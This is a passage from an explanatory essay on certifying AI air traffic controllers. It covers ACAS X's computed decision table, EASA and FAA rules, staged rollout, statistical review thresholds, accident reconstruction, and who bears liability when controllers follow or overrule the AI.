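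A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For every state, it calculates the expected cost of each instruction, using the probabilities of what the aircraft will do next, and keeps the cheapest. In an invented example, a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10:

- If the risk is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected costs are 50 and 20, so the best choice is to alert.
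- If the risk is 0.08% without an alert and 0.02% with one, the expected costs are 8 and 12, so the best choice is to wait.

The full calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the best instruction.

Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to delay the alert until one is clearly above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues could explain the delay as a way to avoid giving an early instruction that might turn out to be wrong and need reversing.

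The developers tested ACAS X on radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given alerts. They also used randomly generated encounters that were statistically similar to real traffic, simulations of particular procedures with added mistakes by pilots and controllers, and encounters designed to be unusually difficult. After six rounds of testing and adjustment, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision to 4.8% of what it would have been with no warning system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. The number of alerts fell in most but not all situations.

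| Normal, safe procedure | Alerts from TCAS | Alerts from ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Kochenderfer and colleagues knew why the results were worse for parallel approaches. They had left this procedure out of the model they used for the optimisation, so the table was optimised for conditions in which it never occurs.

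Other researchers could check the system mathematically as well as by simulation. Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, used a method that calculates the probability of a bad outcome over all the paths a model allows. More problems still came up in the first implementations of the equipment, and EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 "MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality"* (2019) announced changes to the European equipment standard to correct them.

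The FAA began developing the system in 2008, according to FlightGlobal. ICAO recognised ACAS Xa in November 2022, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed airlines to use it instead of TCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had rejected a request to make it compulsory on new aircraft, saying in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) that the benefits were mostly operational and the evidence of improvement was too weak to justify a requirement. EASA therefore needed less evidence to permit the new system than to require it.

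The FAA describes ACAS X as a product of machine learning, but it differs from a neural network in ways that matter for approval. Nobody can grasp the 10 million entries in its table as a whole, but an engineer can pick any entry, see how each alternative was scored and repeat the calculation that produced it. She can also state exactly what the table optimizes, because the developers wrote down the scoring rules and the model of how aircraft move. A network trained by trial and reward also has a written goal, but training only approximates the best decisions, and no one can list the situations in which the approximation is poor.

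A table is practical because collision avoidance is a small problem with few possible instructions. If each additional aircraft multiplied the number of states by 1,000, a table for ten aircraft would need about 10³¹ entries. ACAS X is therefore a good precedent for accepting computed decisions after extensive simulation, but a weaker one for accepting a network that controls a whole sector. It also replaced a machine with a long record, and the developers could run both systems on the same encounters.

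### What regulators ask of AI in aviation

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The rules are meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA's earlier guidance classes these kinds of AI as Levels 1 and 2, and AI that acts partly or fully without supervision as Level 3. Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's AI controllers between Levels 2 and 3.

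Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA would set requirements according to how much authority a system has and how seriously it could affect safety. The framework covers explainability, technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned to complete the work with a second proposal in 2026, which would connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules.

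These proposals respond to the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, give users enough information to interpret the output, allow human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not define that level by human performance. It leaves EU lawmakers to take these duties into account when they write aviation rules. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's general high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The maker of an AI controller would have to watch the timetable for EASA's rules instead.

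The FAA's roadmap covers aircraft but not air traffic control. It treats explainability as a research topic rather than a condition of approval. The FAA even proposes an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes, but gives no date for it. In a separate research plan for certifying AI in the American airspace system, the FAA acknowledges that existing practices do not address learning from data or explainability.

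The FAA distinguishes sharply between systems that stop learning before they enter service and systems that continue to learn. Every new version of a system that has stopped learning must go through safety assurance again. The FAA regards systems that continue to learn as a research problem, because each copy could change after approval. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for the most safety-critical learned systems within three to five years.

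Under the FAA's roadmap, a designer must show that a system does its intended job and that any failure has acceptable consequences. Human-level performance is not a criterion. EASA expects its rules to maintain aviation's current level of safety, a standard that applies to the whole operation rather than to one controller. Showing only that an AI had fewer losses of separation than human controllers would therefore not satisfy either regulator. The human record is still relevant, because nobody can tell whether an AI maintains the current level of safety without measuring what people achieve now.

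### From shadow trial to limited autonomy

The FAA wants companies to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, such as small drones. An authority could similarly give an AI controller more control in stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Gives clearances that nobody carries out | It copes with live data, and its clearances would keep aircraft apart despite slow climbs and radio failures |
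| Advice | Suggests clearances to a human controller | Randomly chosen shifts with advice have no more losses than other shifts, and controllers stop most of the bad suggestions that testers insert in a simulator |
| Supervised control | Issues clearances that a human can overrule | Its own rate is no worse than the human rate, and supervisors take over successfully in unannounced drills |
| Limited autonomy | Controls one sector within set limits, with a human on call | Monitoring finds no deterioration before the authority relaxes any limit |

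A good record at one stage does not automatically justify moving to the next, because each step removes a protection. If an AI under supervision has three losses of separation in 10,000 conflicts, and replays show that its supervisors prevented another 12, its own rate is 1.5 per 1,000, not 0.3.

Limited autonomy also needs a realistic plan for handing traffic back to a human controller. If the controller needs two minutes to understand a sector she has not been watching, she cannot prevent a conflict that is one minute away. The AI would have to warn her earlier, or the separate safety program would have to keep aircraft apart until she was ready.

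Before the trial begins, the authority should publish the conditions for each stage and the results that would send the system back to the previous one. The FAA's head named no specific benchmarks for expanding SMART, so outsiders could not check whether the software had met any.

### Choosing when to trigger a review

Once the AI is in service, the authority has to distinguish bad luck from a real problem. Suppose human controllers have one serious loss of separation in every 10,000 hours, and the authority will review the AI if it has three or more in its first 10,000 hours. An AI that merely equals humans will trigger the review with probability:

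1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) = 0.08

So 8% of systems as good as humans would face a review because of chance alone. The next table shows how other thresholds would work.

| Events that trigger a review | AI equal to humans | Twice the human rate | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 58% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 35% | 73% |

With a threshold of three, an AI that is twice as dangerous as humans goes unreviewed 68% of the time. A threshold of two lowers this to 41%, but more than a quarter of acceptable systems then trigger a review.

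More data can improve both figures. If the authority waits for 50,000 hours and reviews the AI if it has had at least nine serious losses, it will review 7% of systems that equal humans and 67% of those that are twice as bad. But by then, a system that is twice as bad will have had ten serious losses on average, five more than humans would have had. The authority could use both rules, so that a very bad system triggers an early review and a moderately bad one a later review.

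The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of periods checked. If the authority applies the three-event rule separately to ten successive periods of 10,000 hours, an AI as reliable as humans has a 57% chance of triggering at least one review. A review should therefore begin with an investigation and perhaps tighter limits, not automatic withdrawal.

An average over the AI's whole time in use would hide a deterioration. Suppose it has 10 events in its first 100,000 hours, and then an update doubles its rate. After another 10,000 hours it will have about 12 events in 110,000 hours, which is only 9% above the human rate.

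Statisticians use a running score called a CUSUM to detect such changes. To look for a doubled rate, the authority adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each event, subtracts 1 for every 10,000 hours, and never lets the score fall below zero. Three events within 3,000 hours raise the score from zero to about 1.8, while three events 10,000 hours apart never raise it above 0.7. The authority must still choose the score that triggers a review, which involves the same compromise between false alarms and missed deterioration.

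Such a rule would not work for collisions because they are too rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the risk for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision in 100 million flight hours. The authority therefore has to monitor more common events, such as losses of separation, clearances that the safety program blocks, and occasions when a human takes over.

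Some events deserve a review however few of them there have been. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes a fault in version 7.0 of TCAS that became known only after airlines had begun using it. If two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while both climbed or descended, the system could fail to reverse an instruction that was no longer working. This happened in the 2002 collision at Überlingen. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had told the Boeing's crew to climb once the other aircraft was descending.

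Eurocontrol reports eight more such cases in European airspace over the following five years. The standard for a corrected version came out in 2008, but Europe made that version compulsory only in 2015. Engineers could read every rule in version 7.0. This did not prevent the fault, but it let them correct the faulty logic directly. A single loss of separation in which an AI controller gave no instruction should be enough for a review, especially if the same software controls many sectors.

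### Reconstructing an accident

Investigators could learn a lot about an accident without following the AI's reasoning. Recordings would show the AI's data and clearances, which software version was running, what the human controller could see and what she did.

If the maker has kept an exact copy of the software and any random settings, investigators can rerun the situation and change one thing at a time. Suppose the AI cleared an aircraft to climb through another aircraft's level. Investigators find that it repeats the mistake in 900 of 1,000 variations in which the other aircraft's altitude is missing for one radar update, and in none of 1,000 variations with complete data. They have found a condition that leads to the mistake, so the authority can require the AI to hand over control or stop issuing climbs when altitude data are missing.

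But investigators would not know whether other kinds of missing data cause the same mistake, and would have to test each one. They might also find no clear pattern if many small changes each made the mistake disappear. After an accident involving a human controller, investigators can ask her what she believed about the traffic. Her memory may be wrong, but her answer can help them decide what to look for.

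### Who answers for the decision

The FAA insists that an AI is a tool and cannot be accountable. It says that as automation takes over tasks from people, responsibility for those tasks moves from the operator to the system's designer, unless the law assigns it elsewhere. The FAA was writing about aircraft, but the principle also suits an AI that issues clearances on its own.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a human controller shares the decision with the system. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), both air traffic controllers, imagine a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from a neural network, after which something goes wrong. They conclude that the organisation that uses the black box is responsible for it. That organisation chooses where to use the system, how many people supervise it and what training they get. The maker should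 still answer for its test results and the limits it recommended, and the authority should answer for accepting them.

The AI could give a fatal instruction even if everyone did what the approval required. An injured passenger would then need a way to claim compensation without proving negligence. According to Keane and colleagues, Britain's Law Commission has been examining liability for autonomous flight.

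### Controllers who follow or overrule the AI

Aviation depends on people reporting their own mistakes, so it has a principle called just culture. EU law protects front-line staff from punishment for actions, omissions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Just culture would usually protect a controller who followed a bad suggestion. Baumgartner and Malakis point out that controllers received no formal training on AI and its limitations, so it would be hard to blame them for failing to recognise a mistake. They think just culture may need redefining for AI, but their example suggests that the existing definition is adequate, because it already ties blame to training. The larger gap is in the training, which would have to teach controllers the situations in which the system is known to fail.

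A controller who overruled the AI and caused a loss of separation needs the same protection. Critics could say she ignored a system with a better record than hers. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 clearances, one of them dangerous, and she overrules ten that look wrong, including the dangerous one. Nine of her interventions were unnecessary, but if they only caused short delays, she was right to make all ten. An investigator should ask whether intervening was reasonable given what she could see, even if the clearance she overruled would have been safe.

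Punishing controllers for overruling the AI or for following it would also damage the monitoring. Controllers who expected blame for overruling it would do so less often, and the authority might mistake the drop for an improvement in the software. Those who expected blame for following it might overrule it constantly or stop reporting its odd suggestions. The air traffic company should therefore tell controllers before the system enters service when they must follow it, when they may overrule it, and that they will not be punished for an honest mistake either way.
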